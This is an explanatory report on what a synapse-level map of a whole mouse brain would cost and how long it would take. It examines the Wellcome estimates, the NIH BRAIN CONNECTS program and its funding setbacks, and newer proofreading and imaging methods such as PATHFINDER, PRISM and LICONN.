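# Feasibility and cost estimates for a whole mouse brain connectome

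## How a mouse brain is mapped and what the Wellcome report says each step costs

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and of their synapses, the contacts where one neuron passes a signal to another. Sydney Brenner's group in Cambridge published the first complete connectome, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, in the mid-1980s. *Mental Maps*, an article in the Cambridge University science magazine BlueSci, reports that the work took around 15 years, although the worm has only about 300 neurons. The group had to trace each neuron by hand through stacks of electron microscope images.

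Insect brains are the largest that have been completely mapped so far. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) mapped the brain of an adult female fruit fly, which has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. The mouse is the usual next target. Its brain has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as the fly's, in a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres.

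So far researchers have mapped the mouse brain only in pieces. The best-known piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, on which the MICrONS project published its main papers in April 2025. BioTechniques' *What is connectomics?* describes how the researchers recorded neural activity while a mouse watched video clips, then cut the same tissue into more than 25,000 sections and imaged them. A Princeton University team used software to reconstruct over 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. One of the project's leaders said the data were unique because structure and function came from one experiment (Princeton University, 2025). But a cubic millimetre is only about one five-hundredth of the brain. Many of its axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's output) leave the block and connect to cells that nobody imaged, which is a large part of the reason for wanting to map the whole brain.

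The standard estimate of what a whole mouse brain connectome would take comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British research charity Wellcome. Its first author is Gregory Jefferis, a Cambridge neuroscientist who also worked on the fly connectome. The report draws on published evidence and the opinions of specialists (50, according to BlueSci), so its costs are informed judgements rather than recorded spending from a pilot project.

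Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapted the report's cost estimates into a chart, and Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay, restated many of the same numbers. Payne works at E11 Bio, a non-profit developing a method to remove most of the proofreading, and so has some interest in proofreading looking expensive. Together the two works give this budget:

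| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staining and cutting | not priced separately | not priced separately |
| Imaging | 5 years with 20 microscopes | $200-300 million |
| Alignment and segmentation | 2 years | $800 million |
| Proofreading | 7-15 years | $7-21 billion |

Schons estimates that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* rounds the report's estimates to about 15 years and $10 billion. That cost is far higher than the "hundreds of millions of dollars" that *What connectomics can learn from genomics* (Chen and Flint, 2021) quoted for an earlier proposal to map the mouse brain, which is roughly what the Wellcome report allots to imaging alone.

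### Staining and cutting

Technicians preserve the brain chemically and soak it in heavy metals such as osmium, which stick to cell membranes and make them visible under an electron microscope. They then harden the tissue in resin and cut it with a diamond knife into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. The sections must be this thin because the finest axons are about 50 nanometres across. If several neighbouring sections tear or go missing, an axon on one side of the gap may have a few plausible continuations on the other.

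The MICrONS sections are about 40 nanometres thick. Cutting a whole mouse brain into sections that thin would produce 12.5 square metres of tissue, and the sections would all have to be kept in order and imaged at a resolution of a few nanometres.

This step is probably cheap compared with the others, but a budget doesn't reflect its risk well, because no later step can recover tissue that the knife destroyed or the stain didn't reach.

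### Imaging

Light microscopes cannot separate details much closer together than 200 nanometres, but the gap between the two sides of a synapse is only 20 to 30 nanometres wide. Electron microscopy (EM) can resolve both this gap and the thinnest axons. The Wellcome estimate assumes EM throughout. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve enough detail, has since become a serious alternative.

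The amount of data depends on the size of the voxel, the smallest volume element of a 3D image. With voxels 10 nanometres on a side, a millimetre is 100,000 voxels long and a cubic millimetre holds 10¹⁵ of them. At one byte each, the 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels in 500 cubic millimetres take up 500 petabytes (a petabyte is one million gigabytes), the figure Schons reports. The earlier proposal, the 2020 position paper *The mind of a mouse*, estimated about twice as much, "roughly 1 million terabytes" as quoted by Chen and Flint. Smaller voxels could account for the difference. EM pixels are usually much narrower than the section is thick, and a pixel 4 nanometres wide in a 33-nanometre section makes a voxel of 528 cubic nanometres, about half the volume of a 10-nanometre cube.

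Twenty microscopes running for five years make 100 microscope-years, so each must image 5 cubic millimetres a year. That is about 160 million voxels per second, averaged over the whole year, including time spent on maintenance and sample changes.

That looks demanding but plausible. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) lists 326 days of imaging for a sample of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, on a multibeam microscope that scans with dozens of electron beams. At that rate of 1.1 cubic millimetres a year, the mouse project would need instruments four to five times as productive. But *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) puts the fastest reported net rate at 300 million pixels per second, nearly double what the plan requires at 10-nanometre voxels.

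The cost estimate also looks about right. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* uses a figure of $4 million per multibeam microscope, so 20 would cost $80 million. That leaves $120-220 million, or $1.2-2.2 million per microscope per year, for staff, upkeep and sample handling.

The budget above leaves out storage. Payne, citing the Wellcome report, says keeping one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, but doesn't say for how long. At a typical list price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing 500 petabytes costs $120 million a year, so $1 billion would cover a little over eight years. A project that compressed its images as they came off the microscopes would pay much less.

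### Alignment and segmentation

The microscopes produce flat image tiles that are slightly warped and misaligned with their neighbours. Software aligns the tiles into a continuous volume. In the next step, segmentation, a neural network trained on examples labelled by people divides the volume into separate neurons by identifying which voxels belong to the same cell.

Other networks find the synapses. For the fly brain, Dorkenwald and colleagues used software that marks each synapse as a pair of points, one on the sending side and one on the receiving side. Looking up which neuron contains each point turns the set of neuron shapes into a wiring diagram.

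Payne's chart lists alignment and segmentation at $400 million a year for two years. This is more than twice the imaging budget, yet people discuss it less than any other item. It works out to $1.6 million per petabyte, presumably mostly for computing.

### Proofreading

Segmentation software makes split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join two neurons into one. An axon one millimetre long crosses about 25,000 sections, and a large mouse neuron can have centimetres of axon, so even a very low error rate leaves few large neurons correctly reconstructed. Merge errors do disproportionate damage because a single false join assigns all of one neuron's synapses to another.

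Proofreading means finding and correcting these errors, and so far people have done most of it. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg et al., 2025) describes the proofreading of a male fruit fly's connectome. Proofreaders first reattached cell bodies that the software had separated from their main fibre, then cut apart the major false merges in every segment with enough synapses to matter. They repeated the main procedures for each part of the nervous system as its images became available. Twenty-nine experts spent an estimated 44 person-years on the work over three years.

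The female fly's brain map took an estimated 33 person-years, according to *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, an announcement by UKRI, Britain's public research funder. More than 76 laboratories and 287 researchers shared the work with volunteers from the public. At 2,000 hours per person-year, the 33 person-years come to 66,000 hours, or 28 minutes per neuron. The same calculation gives 32 minutes per neuron for the male fly, which has about 166,000 neurons.

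Mouse neurons are far larger and branch more. Schons says that proofreading one takes at least 40 hours and costs about $1,000, and that the MICrONS volume is still being proofread.

### How many person-years?

Published accounts of the Wellcome report disagree about its most important number. Wellcome's own summary page has manual proofreading at about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Mineault and colleagues read the same report as 300,000 to 1 million. Dividing each figure by 70 million neurons, and the $7-21 billion by each figure, gives:

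| Total effort | Hours per neuron | Implied cost per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 person-years | 2.9 | $35-105 |
| 300,000 to 1 million person-years | 8.6-29 | $10.50-11.70 |

(The second row pairs the low cost with the low effort and the high cost with the high effort.)

The larger reading fits the budget better. Its high end is about three times its low end, and the same is true of the costs, so the hourly rate stays nearly constant. A rate of around $11 an hour is also believable for outsourced work, and the fly connectome's author list does include staff of SixEleven, a company in Davao City in the Philippines. With only 100,000 person-years, the top of the cost range would mean paying each proofreader $210,000 a year.

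The proofreading figures in Payne's chart don't agree. The chart lists $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which comes to $14-30 billion, but gives a total of $7-21 billion. Schons repeats the $7-21 billion, so probably the total is right and the yearly rate or the duration is wrong.

Nearly all of these numbers fit if the plan was to employ about 100,000 proofreaders at $20,000 a year each, which would make 100,000 the size of the workforce and not the total effort. The proofreaders would cost $2 billion a year, or $7-21 billion over 3.5 to 10.5 years, and would do 350,000 to just over 1 million person-years of work. If they started after five years of imaging and two of segmentation, they would finish between about year 10 and year 17, and Schons gives 17 years as the maximum. This reconstruction relies on rounded numbers and might be wrong, but it seems likelier than the alternatives.

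The fly offers an independent check, and it turns out to be a loose one. Scaling up the 33 person-years gives very different answers depending on what one assumes the work is proportional to:

| Effort proportional to | Mouse-to-fly ratio | Person-years for a mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 500 | 17,000 |
| Number of synapses | 2,000 | 66,000 |
| Brain volume, using Payne's ratio | 6,500 | 215,000 |
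| Volume of neuropil | 29,000 | 940,000 |

The synapse row compares the 130 million synapses that software detected in the fly with the number that 500 cubic millimetres would hold at the MICrONS density. The fly has 0.0175 cubic millimetres of neuropil, the tangle of fibres and synapses between the cell bodies. The last row counts the entire mouse brain as neuropil, so it overstates the ratio somewhat. Scaling by neuron count is surely too optimistic, because errors accumulate along the length of a fibre and mouse fibres are much longer. Beyond that, the fly data don't show whether the work would take 100,000 person-years or a million.

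Taking Schons's 40 hours as an average would push the total higher still, to 1.4 million person-years, and $1,000 per neuron would make it $70 billion. That is probably too pessimistic. More than half of a mouse's neurons sit in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells, which are among the smallest neurons in the brain. If 40 million small cells took half an hour each and the other 30 million took 40 hours, the total would be about 610,000 person-years, in the middle of the range that Mineault and colleagues give. (The half hour is a guess. Granule cells branch little, but their axons are long and very thin, and software loses thin axons easily.)

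The total also depends on how accurate the map has to be. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*, note that it is still hard to estimate how many corrections are enough for a meaningful analysis. They propose tracking simple global statistics of the wiring diagram, which level off predictably as corrections accumulate. A project that stopped proofreading at that point might need far fewer hours than one that completed every axon.

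### Proofreading's share of the budget

Payne puts proofreading at more than 95% of total project costs, and Mineault and colleagues at over 97%. The budget only partly supports these figures. With imaging at $300 million and segmentation at $800 million, proofreading makes up 95% of the total if it costs $21 billion, but 86% if it costs $7 billion. Leaving out segmentation raises the share to 96-99%, which may explain the higher claims. Keeping segmentation and adding $1 billion for storage lowers it to 77-91%.

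Proofreading is the largest cost under any of these assumptions, but its exact share matters for judging proposed savings. If proofreading were free and nothing else changed, the project would cost $1.1 billion instead of $8-22 billion, a reduction of roughly 7 to 20 times. Any larger saving has to come partly from cheaper imaging and segmentation.

### What the report recommends

Wellcome recommends aiming for a whole mouse connectome within 10 to 15 years. With 2023 methods, the project could take up to 17 years and miss that target, so meeting it depends on faster proofreading. The report calls for targeted investment along the whole pipeline to reduce risk and narrow the uncertainty in costs and timelines. That seems sensible, since the largest cost is uncertain by a factor of three and the effort behind it possibly by a factor of ten. Wellcome expects only a handful of centres worldwide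 to image a whole mouse brain, but the later software stages could be done at many more sites.

The report also asks for connectomes of many smaller volumes of mouse brain, from tissue in which researchers have recorded neural activity or labelled particular molecules, much as MICrONS did for activity. A single wiring diagram doesn't show what the neurons were doing or how much another mouse would differ, and Chen and Flint stress that each mouse brain is unique. Wellcome has since funded work toward the plan through a grant held by Jefferis and two others, *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* (2024). The work is to run from the first vertebrate connectomes to the mouse.

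## The NIH BRAIN CONNECTS program: what it funds and what it has to prove

Wellcome's budget is based on expert judgement. A better estimate would come from running every step on a piece of brain large enough to show what each step costs. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, set out to do roughly that with BRAIN CONNECTS (BRAIN Initiative Connectivity Across Scales). The BRAIN Initiative is a US government effort, running since 2014, to develop new tools for studying the brain.

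An advisory group had proposed reconstructing an entire mouse brain at nanometre resolution as a project for the Initiative's second phase. NIH and the Department of Energy held five workshops on the idea in spring 2021, and NIH published its calls for applications in February 2022.

### Five years of testing before a decision

NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, the 2022 call for centres working on human and monkey brains, describes the first grants as the first phase of an anticipated ten-year program. Grantees spend five years developing the technology and testing it on parts of a brain. NIH then uses their results to help decide whether to fund another five years, in which centres would map whole brains. The call refers to this second period only as "potential", so NIH has not committed to paying for a mouse connectome.

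NIH's *Notice of Intent to Publish a Funding Opportunity Announcement for BRAIN Initiative* (2021) set out what prospective mouse centres would have to show. They would need a complete pipeline, from tissue to shared data, that maps connections between individual cells down to the synapse. They could work on part of the brain or spinal cord if it was large enough to prove that whole-brain mapping is feasible, and they had to use it to test hypotheses about how a circuit's structure relates to its function. NIH also wanted "lossless imaging and reconstruction across large distances". Grantees were to develop shared metrics for comparing methods and assessing the cost of scaling up to entire brains.

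For human and monkey brains, NIH asks only for a projection map, which shows which regions the long axons run between but leaves out individual synapses. NIH's advisers considered a synapse-level human connectome out of reach for now. Success with human tissue under this program would therefore not bring a synapse-level human connectome much closer. The mouse projects instead test the methods it would need.

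### The first round of grants

In September 2023 NIH announced 11 grants involving collaborators at more than 40 institutions. The grants are projected to total $150 million over five years, which matches the $30 million a year in the 2021 notice.

Five of the grants fund the development of electron microscopy for the mouse brain. Two of these support large centres, and the other three pay for work on faster or cheaper microscopes and on ways to match neurons in a connectome to cell types known from gene activity.

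Another three grants fund work that uses genetic barcodes. Researchers give each neuron its own random genetic sequence, which spreads along the axon, then sequence tissue from elsewhere in the brain to find where the axon went. One project aims to map neurons' projections in the marmoset, a small monkey. Another uses a barcoded rabies virus, which crosses synapses, to trace which cells connect.

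The remaining three projects image human and monkey brains, using tools such as very strong MRI magnets and intense X-ray sources. So only part of the $150 million supports work relevant to the mouse connectome, although the full amount is often cited as the funding for that effort.

### The two mouse centres

Jeff Lichtman of Harvard leads one of the centres, which aims to produce a connectome of 10 cubic millimetres of the hippocampal formation, a region important for memory and spatial navigation. That is ten times the MICrONS volume and 2% of the brain. Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* puts the hippocampus at 2-3% of the mouse brain, or 10-15 cubic millimetres, so the sample could include most of the hippocampus.

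According to the grant abstract, which HigherGov's *Brain Connects* page reproduces, the team first scans a whole brain with X-rays to locate the region. It then cuts the tissue into sections thicker than the usual few tens of nanometres. A multibeam microscope images the surface of a section, an ion beam shaves off a thin layer, and the two steps repeat until the section is gone. Thicker sections mean fewer cuts and less warping, but the ion beam destroys the tissue, so the team can't re-image a layer if the first image is bad.

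The team expects its images to fill tens of petabytes. Multiplying that by 50 gives roughly an exabyte (1,000 petabytes) for the whole brain, which is closer to the 2020 position paper's figure than to the 500 petabytes Schons reports.

The Harvard centre was to receive roughly $30 million from NIH over five years. HigherGov's award data list $21.5 million committed by September 2025, which neither confirms nor rules out that total. Google Research contributes computing and analysis without NIH money, so the work costs more than the grant.

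The other centre is at the Allen Institute, a research non-profit in Seattle whose staff cut and imaged the MICrONS tissue. The team plans to section an entire hemisphere and image it all at a resolution of 120 nanometres. That is too coarse to show synapses or the thinnest axons, but it should be enough to show cell bodies and torn, missing or badly stained sections. The team would then image up to 10 cubic millimetres at synaptic resolution, in places along the loop that connects the cortex, the basal ganglia (a group of structures involved in choosing actions) and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex.

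The coarse pass needs relatively few pixels. A pixel 120 nanometres wide covers 900 times the area of a 4-nanometre one, so imaging the hemisphere, which is about 250 cubic millimetres, takes fewer pixels than imaging a third of a cubic millimetre at full resolution.

### What 10 cubic millimetres would show about 500

The two centres plan to stain and cut pieces of tissue much larger than their 10 cubic millimetres. Size matters for staining because stain soaks in from the surface and the time it needs grows roughly with the square of the depth, so a method that works on a small block can fail in the middle of a brain. The Harvard team lists whole-brain staining among the advances it needs, and the Allen team would cut half a brain. If both succeed, staining and cutting a whole brain would require scaling up by a factor of two at most.

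The risk of losing sections is harder to judge from a small sample. A 10-cubic-millimetre cube is 2.15 millimetres on a side and yields about 54,000 sections of 40 nanometres. A mouse brain is more than a centimetre long and would yield over 250,000. If 1% of sections went missing at random, the expected number of places in the whole brain with three consecutive losses would be only about 0.25, which is tolerable. Clustered damage, for instance from a chipped knife, is a greater danger. An accident that happens once per 200,000 sections would probably not show up in a 10-cubic-millimetre block, though it might show up in the Allen hemisphere.

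A sample this size is weakest as a test of tracing long axons. The hippocampal formation is a good choice because many of its connections run between its own parts, but axons still enter and leave it, and software that can follow an axon for two millimetres may fail over five centimetres. Suppose that one error per centimetre of axon remains after proofreading, scattered at random. A 2-millimetre axon then has an 82% chance of being error-free, while a 5-centimetre axon has less than a 1% chance. A reconstruction could therefore look excellent inside the sample and still be useless for the brain's longest connections. Testing on the hippocampus also doesn't measure how well the software works in the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons.

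Finishing the 10 cubic millimetre sample would not by itself show that imaging is fast enough for a whole brain. A centre with two microscopes could finish in three years with each running at a third of the speed that Wellcome's plan requires. A more useful result is how much one microscope images in a normal year, including breakdowns. The Harvard team plans to track the throughput of a single microscope to judge the cost of a whole brain. At 10 cubic millimetres every five years, one centre would need 250 years to image the brain, which is consistent with Zimmer's (2025) statement in The New York Times that the work would take decades or centuries with current methods.

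### The program's budget against Wellcome's

NIH seems not to have published a whole-brain cost estimate of its own. Its calls give no such figure and leave it to the grantees to collect the evidence. Wellcome's numbers can still serve as a yardstick if one assumes that costs grow in proportion to volume:

| Step | Whole brain | 10 cubic millimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200-300 million | $4-6 million |
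| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | $16 million |
| Proofreading | $7-21 billion | $140-420 million |
| Total | $8-22 billion | $160-440 million |

By this measure, the Harvard centre can afford to image and segment its sample but not to proofread it. Even if Google covered all of the segmentation, a $30 million grant would leave at most $26 million after imaging, less than a fifth of the lowest proofreading figure. In its abstract, the team promises a proofread reconstruction, with undergraduates doing some of the work. Unless proofreading becomes far cheaper during the project, the team will correct only a fraction of the neurons. In that case, the project would produce a good estimate of imaging costs but a poor estimate of proofreading costs, the largest item in the budget.

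The whole program, including its human and monkey projects, costs less than 2% of Wellcome's estimate for one mouse brain. If NIH funded a second phase at the same $150 million and spent all of it on a single mouse brain, costs would have to fall by a factor of roughly 50 to 150 from Wellcome's estimate. Otherwise NIH would need a much larger budget or partners to share the cost.

### Cuts, cancellations and new awards

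The BRAIN Initiative's budget fell by 40% in the 2024 fiscal year. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Notices of change for select BRAIN Initiative funding opportunities* (2024) lists the calls and deadlines the initiative cancelled as a result, and warns that the cut would also limit grants the following year.

That July, NIH also closed a BRAIN CONNECTS call early. The call, *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales Data Coordinating Center (BRAIN CONNECTS DCC)*, had invited applications to run the program's shared data systems and prepare for datasets approaching an exabyte. The Allen Institute still won an award under it in January 2025, and NIH had committed $4.7 million by August 2026, according to HigherGov. The centre's tasks include evaluating how well the competing technologies perform and scale before any whole-brain phase.

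The program suffered a larger setback in 2025, when the Trump administration cancelled two of its grants as part of a wider termination of federal funding at Harvard. The government accused the university of failing to confront racial discrimination and antisemitic harassment, an accusation unrelated to the quality of the research. According to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*, one of the grants was Lichtman's, which had paid $3.3 million the year before. Ila Fiete, an MIT neuroscientist on the project, called the loss "a big blow for the field". Harvard offered temporary funding, and the collaborators looked into moving the grant to another institution.

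The Harvard physicist Aravinthan Samuel held the second grant, which was worth $1.1 million the year before and addresses imaging costs. His team modified an ordinary single-beam electron microscope to scan each section quickly at low quality, while software picks out the spots that need a slower second scan. The team reports a more than tenfold speedup and hopes to match multibeam microscopes at little extra cost.

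A judge restored Harvard's federal funding in September 2025 (The Harvard Crimson, *Harvard’s Funds Are Back. Can Its Scientists Trust the Government Again?*, 2025). Agencies soon began telling researchers that their grants were back, but the money had not yet started to arrive (Patel, Rai and Sundar, *Federal Agencies Begin Notifying Harvard Researchers of Reinstated Funds*, 2025).

Lichtman's grant was probably among those restored, and it seems to have stayed at Harvard. Find Trial's *Center creating ultra-detailed mouse brain wiring maps*, a third-party listing reviewed in June 2026, shows the project as active there. HigherGov also lists it as ongoing, but this is weak evidence because HigherGov gives Samuel's grant the same status in an entry last changed in August 2025, before the reported restoration. Samuel's grant was due to end in July 2026 in any case, and it is unclear whether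 the team recovered the lost months.

Neither mouse centre appears to have published how much tissue it had imaged by late 2026. The Harvard grant is due to end in August 2028, which leaves less than two years to produce the evidence NIH wanted for its decision.

Meanwhile, the program has kept making smaller awards. In August 2025 the Allen Institute received one, now worth $4.3 million according to HigherGov, for LICONN, a method that uses light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. In May 2026 NIH reissued its call for specialized technology projects. The new call, again titled *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, offers $10 million in the first year for three to six awards of up to three years each. NIH issued no companion call for new centres. Applicants can't pass any of the money to foreign partners, which would complicate a collaboration like the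 Harvard centre's, which includes Cambridge University.

The new call keeps the ten-year plan and the goal of mapping the mouse brain at synapse level. But its projects can start between April 2027 and July 2028, so some could still be developing technology in 2031, three years after production of whole-brain maps was supposed to begin.

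## Cheaper imaging and proofreading since 2023

At Wellcome's prices, the Harvard centre's grant wouldn't cover proofreading even 2% of a mouse brain. Since 2023 researchers have tried to cut proofreading costs with software that makes fewer errors and molecular labels that make neighbouring neurons look different. Others are trying to replace electron microscopes with cheaper light microscopes. Some advocates now think a mouse connectome could cost $100 million or less, but that would require nearly all of these methods to work on a whole brain.

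### PATHFINDER

Google Research released its neuron-tracing software PATHFINDER in May 2025. Other software first divides electron microscope images into fragments, which leaves most neurons split into multiple pieces. PATHFINDER then identifies which pieces belong to the same neuron.

It does this using shape. For each proposed join, a neural network scores how much the combined piece looks like part of a real neuron, and the system then searches for the best overall set of joins. *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes training the network on pieces of axon that people have already corrected, as positive examples, and pairs of unrelated fragments artificially stuck together, as negative ones. Each example is a cloud of 8,192 points on the surface of the fibre, all within 10 micrometres of one spot.

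The test data came from a block of mouse cortex in which people had proofread every fibre, with 1,795 axons for training and 263 for validation. PATHFINDER left 0.79 errors per millimetre of axon, counting both splits and merges. This is roughly a tenth of the rate of earlier software, but still averages one error every 1.3 millimetres. If the errors fall at random, only about a fifth of 2-millimetre axons would be free of them.

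### What the 80-fold saving measures

Schons says that PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about 80-fold and can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. The second figure is probably the amount of tissue one person can proofread in an hour with the software's help, rather than the speed of the software itself.

The arithmetic supports this reading. Google reports an 84-fold saving, and 67,200 is exactly 84 times 800. At 800 cubic microns an hour, proofreading 500 cubic millimetres would take 625 million hours, or 312,500 person-years, which is very close to the low end of the range that Mineault and colleagues took from the Wellcome report. Rieger and colleagues also divide 300,000 person-years by 84 to calculate what their own improvement is worth.

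On this reading, a whole mouse brain (500 billion cubic microns) would take 7.4 million hours of human work, or about 3,700 person-years, and cost about $80 million at $11 an hour. If we start from Wellcome's high estimate of a million person-years, the result is 11,900 person-years and about $250 million.

The 84-fold saving is relative to an earlier estimate, though, not to people proofreading the same tissue without PATHFINDER. It also looks optimistic given the error rate. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains several kilometres of axon. If we assume 4 kilometres, 0.79 errors per millimetre comes to 3.2 million errors per cubic millimetre and 1.6 billion in the whole brain. Proofreaders would have 17 seconds to fix each one if they were to finish in 7.4 million hours.

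In practice, corrections have taken minutes. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that tracing about 1,500 neurons in the MICrONS volume took over a million manual fixes, or around 670 per neuron. At the 40 hours per neuron that Schons quotes, that is 3.6 minutes per fix. The figure is similar for the male fruit fly connectome, where software automatically made 200,000 merges that *Autoproof* (2025) equates to about four person-years of work, or 2.4 minutes each.

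At 2.4 to 3.6 minutes per fix, 1.6 billion errors would take 32,000 to 47,000 person-years and cost $0.7-1 billion. That is still six to nine times less work than Wellcome's low estimate, but nowhere near 84 times less. (Google's figure could be right if most of the remaining errors are splits that a proofreader can fix with a click, or stray twigs that a useful map can do without. The density of axons also varies across the brain.)

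### How much work a finished map still took

The male fly connectome is the best recent evidence on finished maps, and automation saved only a modest amount of labour there. *Autoproof* learns from past proofreading decisions which merges are worth making, and in one part of the work it can get 90% of the merges with 20% of the effort. Its automatic merging saved four person-years, compared with the 44 that experts spent. The male fly still took slightly longer per neuron than the female, but the two projects aren't strictly comparable because the male map covers the nerve cord as well as the brain.

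Proofreaders of the female fly connectome covered about 265 cubic microns of neuropil per hour. PATHFINDER's figure for the mouse is 67,200 cubic microns per hour, about 250 times higher. Part of the gap arises because fly neurons are much finer than mouse neurons, so more of them fit into the same space. No group has yet finished a large connectome at close to PATHFINDER's rate.

Rieger and colleagues cut PATHFINDER's error rate by another 4.4% by adding artificial neuron shapes to its training data. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) estimate that this would save 157 person-years on a whole mouse brain, over three times the labour that went into the male fly connectome. They also say that human checking is still the most time-consuming step.

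*ConnectomeBench2* (2026) points to a larger saving. It collects more than 716,000 expert proofreading decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly connectomes, and a model trained on them matches human accuracy. Such models could in principle replace most of the remaining labour. But the benchmark scores decisions one at a time, and a mouse connectome would need more than a billion of them, so even a low error rate would produce many mistakes.

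If the 84-fold saving holds, proofreading would cost $83-250 million and would no longer be the main expense. Imaging and segmentation would still cost $1-1.1 billion, more than 80% of the total. Keeping the raw images in the cloud, which Payne puts at over $1 billion, would roughly double that total.

### PRISM

E11 Bio's method, PRISM, changes the tissue so that neurons are easier to tell apart. The researchers inject a mouse's brain with a mixture of 18 viruses, each carrying the gene for a different protein tag. Every neuron picks up a random few of the viruses and makes the corresponding tags, which fill the cell all the way along its axon. The researchers later slice the brain, swell the slices fivefold in a gel and add antibodies that make particular tags glow. Reading all 18 tags and five synaptic proteins takes seven rounds of staining and imaging.

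A neuron either has a given tag or doesn't, so 18 tags allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, including the one with no tags. Even if these barcodes were spread evenly across the mouse's 70 million neurons, about 270 neurons would share each one.

Tracing does not require every neuron in the brain to have a unique barcode. When software loses an axon at a damaged spot, it has to choose among perhaps a few dozen nearby fibres, and only their barcodes need to differ. E11's software therefore compares barcodes only within a limited window.

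The actual barcodes are less varied than 18 tags allow, because each tag reached only about 20% of cells. If the tags are independent, two neurons match on any one tag 68% of the time (4% of pairs both have it and 64% both lack it), and on all 18 about once in 1,000 pairs. With 30 candidate fibres nearby, the chance that a wrong one matches is about 3%, which is tolerable. But across the whole brain, some 70,000 other neurons would share each neuron's barcode, so a barcode alone couldn't connect a distant axon tip to its cell body. Getting each tag into half of the cells would help about as much as going from 18 tags to 32.

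The pilot study covered 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, or one fifty-thousandth of the brain. Payne and colleagues found that 80% of the cells had a unique barcode. Using the barcodes to find the boundaries between neurons let the software trace about four times as far before making an error. Using them again to rejoin broken pieces raised the gain to eight times. The software could also reconnect neurons across gaps in the images, which PATHFINDER's shape test isn't designed to do. This would make lost or torn tissue a much less serious problem.

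This eightfold gain isn't comparable with PATHFINDER's 84-fold saving because the baseline was a single-colour light microscope image, not an electron microscope image. The gain also applies only to neurons that took up the tags, while a connectome needs all neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, say that a virus injected into the bloodstream can reach 5-20% of the brain's cells, and they describe PRISM as unproven at scale. E11 proposes combining the barcodes with a stain that shows every cell, but the pilot didn't do this.

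E11 also seems to be behind its own schedule. In December 2024 Payne planned to increase both the number of barcodes and the volume of tissue about tenfold each year, and to reach a whole mouse brain within five years. From the pilot's volume, that would mean about 0.1 cubic millimetres by December 2025 and 1 cubic millimetre by December 2026. E11 doesn't appear to have released a dataset of even the smaller size, and it was still using 18 tags in October 2025. A whole brain is almost five tenfold increases from the pilot, so the plan left very little room for delay.

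### Replacing the electron microscope

In expansion microscopy, researchers soak a slice of brain in chemicals that form a gel throughout it and anchor its proteins to the gel. They then soften the tissue and add water. The gel swells evenly in all directions and pulls the proteins apart until an ordinary microscope can distinguish them.

PRISM's fivefold expansion isn't enough to trace every axon. LICONN, which Tavakoli and colleagues published in Nature in 2025, repeats the expansion to reach about 16-fold. It also stains nearly all proteins instead of a selected few. Zanichelli and colleagues give its resolution as about 20 nanometres across and 50 nanometres in depth. That was enough to reconstruct all the neurons in small samples of cortex and hippocampus about as accurately as with electron microscopy.

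LICONN took 6.5 hours to image 0.001 cubic millimetres. Scaling up its speed, and the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give for multibeam electron microscopes, gives:

| | Multibeam electron microscope | LICONN on a standard light microscope |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels per second | 100-200 million | 17 million |
| Voxel size (nanometres) | 10 × 10 × 10 | 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 |
| Cubic millimetres per year | 3.2-6.3 | 1.3 |
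| Microscopes to image a mouse brain in 5 years | 16-32 | 74 |

The light microscope records six to twelve times fewer voxels per second, but its voxels are larger, so it covers tissue only about two to five times more slowly. (The electron microscope figures allow for downtime and the LICONN figure probably doesn't, so the real gap is somewhat wider.)

Light microscopes are also much cheaper. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, one of whose three authors works at E11, puts the price of a multibeam electron microscope at $4 million, so 16-32 of them would cost $64-128 million. If a suitable light microscope costs $500,000, which is only a guess, 74 would cost $37 million, about a third to a half as much. Payne expects light microscopes to match electron microscopes for a tenth of the cost, but this relies on faster light-sheet microscopes, which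 illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once. Nobody has yet shown a working pipeline that combines their speed with LICONN's resolution.

The price of electron microscopy is uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues quote running costs of $1,000-5,000 an hour, depending on how much of the time the microscope is in use. At those rates, imaging a mouse brain would cost $0.7-3.5 billion, compared with Wellcome's estimate of $200-300 million. A dedicated project that kept its microscopes busy should pay much less per hour, but the cost comparison with light microscopes depends heavily on which estimate is used.

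LICONN can also show particular molecules in the same images. The researchers labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and others that mark gap junctions, the direct electrical contacts between cells. Electron microscopy usually misses gap junctions.

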